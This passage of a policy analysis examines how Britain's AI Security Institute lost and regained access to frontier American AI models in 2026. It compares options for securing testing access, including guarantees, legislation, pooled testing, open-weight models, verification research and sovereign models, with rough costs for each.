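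The sources mostly describe Canada as a country that lost access. At the G7 summit in June, Prime Minister Mark Carney compared the shutdown of Anthropic's models to the 2008 financial crisis and warned of the risk of relying on a single provider. SC Magazine UK reports that Legion, a legal AI company, went to court after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Leverage or favour?

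AISI's expertise probably helped it regain access. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, so a developer that leaves it out loses some of the best free testing available. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1, and gave it four days with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Britain had also failed in June, when it asked for an exemption for all its users, but succeeded in October, when it needed access only for an institute whose work benefits American companies too.

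Expertise alone cannot explain why AISI lost access in September and regained it in October, because it was just as skilled in both months. Washington changed its decision, and Politico reported that the companies had not objected to the original request. Japan's experience also suggests that access depends on more than expertise, since its government and banks gained access to Mythos without anything like AISI's record in testing.

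On this evidence, access is still a favour, and expertise makes the US government and the companies more willing to grant it. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects them to become less willing, and called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. A developer delaying a launch until AISI had finished its tests would be better evidence of leverage, as would AISI keeping its access after Parliament passed a law that the US government opposed.

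### What a dependent state can do

The Carnegie Endowment wrote when Burnham took office that it was unclear whether, and on what terms, Britain would have access to the most powerful AI. A country in this position should probably start with a written guarantee and a speciality, both fairly cheap, and keep testing open-weight models in case it loses access again. The costs and times below are rough estimates for a country of Britain's size.

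| Option | Cost | Time needed | Washington's likely reaction | Companies' likely reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written guarantee | Little money, but the US may want something in return | Months for a memorandum, years for a treaty | Open to a bilateral deal that it can suspend | Favourable, as it makes the rules clearer |
| Law requiring tests before sale | A few million pounds a year, and later launches at home | One to two years | Hostile | Compliance, but with delayed British launches |
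| Pooled testing with allies | About £10 million a year each, if six countries share a body of AISI's size | One to three years | Suspicious | Mixed: fewer testers to deal with, but more governments to trust |
| Open-weight models | About £4.5 million a year for 15 people | None | Little objection to testing; more to relying on Chinese models | Their consent is unnecessary |
| A speciality such as verification | About £7.5 million a year for 25 people | Two to five years | Favourable if it helps check China's promises | Favourable if it protects their secrets |
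| Own frontier models | Billions of pounds | Many years | Tolerant while the country buys American chips | Wary of a subsidised competitor |

The staff costs assume £300,000 a person, which is AISI's yearly budget divided by its headcount.

A government could seek a written guarantee of access. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme in June, but Washington made no commitments (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks*). Chatham House warns that such a scheme would increase fears of a gap between the countries inside it and those outside. It also notes that the Trump administration prefers bilateral partnerships, which makes a deal with Britain more likely than a global one.

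A useful guarantee would promise AISI the same version of a model that American testers get, with access starting by a set deadline, such as ten days before release. It would also require the US government to give written reasons for any suspension. A treaty would be harder to abandon, but it would need the support of two thirds of the US Senate. A memorandum would be quicker to agree but much weaker. Britain and the United States' 2024 agreement to test models together did not prevent the September request, so a guarantee would mainly make it more embarrassing to cut off access.

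A law could require models to be tested before sale. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues that an institute "has no teeth" if companies can choose whether to show it their models. RUSI's analysis compares the EU's published legal powers favourably with an American scheme that uses a classified threshold. Narayan told Sandle that the government would consider regulation if circumstances changed, and MPs have already pressed for statutory powers.

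Under a British law, as under the EU's rules, companies could launch elsewhere first, and Britain's much smaller market would give them more reason to. Suppose a developer earns 4% of a model's revenue in Britain and AISI needs a month for its tests. Delaying the launch everywhere would cost the developer about 8% of a year's revenue from the model, twice what it would lose by leaving Britain altogether. AISI would therefore probably be testing a model already available abroad. The law would also be useless against an order like June's, because Anthropic could not obey the British law without breaking American law.

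Allies that pooled their testing would have a larger market than any one of them and could share the cost of staff and secure premises. Chatham House recommends more cooperation among middle powers, and RUSI wants governments and companies to agree on published criteria for who gets access and why. Both steps would make it harder for Washington to treat each country separately.

The group would be hard to keep together. If the United States offered Japan early access and refused the others, Japan would have to give up real protection for its banks to show solidarity with Britain. Pooling also does nothing to overcome a general ban like the one in June, when the US government shut out every foreign country at once.

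Once AISI has downloaded an open-weight model, no government can stop the institute from testing it. Many countries are also building on open models for their own use. RUSI cites Singapore's national programme, which uses Alibaba's Qwen, and Latin America's Latam-GPT.

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, so a testing body that could see only open-weight models would probably learn of a new hacking ability that much later. That is too late to warn hospitals before the first attackers get access to the closed model. But testing open-weight models keeps testers in practice and their tools up to date, so they can start at once when access to closed models returns. This testing would become less useful if China also restricted its best models.

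Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to develop expertise that is valuable even without early access to models. Their suggestions include verification, which means checking whether a company or country is keeping a promise about AI, ideally without seeing its secrets. They also suggest technology for identifying AI agents and tracing what they do. They propose that AISI work on such subjects with ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research.

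Verification suits Britain because the United States and China might each distrust a method that the other had designed. If a British method became part of an agreement between them, both would have a reason to keep British experts involved. However, the research may fail, and the two countries may never sign an agreement that requires it. The United States could also copy a published method and use it without British help, so Britain would need to keep improving it.

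The June ban strengthened the case for Britain to have its own models, which no foreign government could switch off. Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, which is more than eight years of AISI's budget but small compared with what the leading American developers can raise. Private investors also plan to put £1 billion into infrastructure. RUSI reports that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK intends to design a "fully sovereign" British frontier model.

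A British model could keep hospitals and the armed forces working during another ban, even if it were a year behind the best. It would also give AISI complete access to at least one model, including its training records, which American companies do not share. But criminals and foreign spies will use whichever model is best at hacking, and that will probably still be American or Chinese. AISI would need to test those models too, so a successful British model would reduce Britain's dependence on other countries much more for using AI than for testing it.
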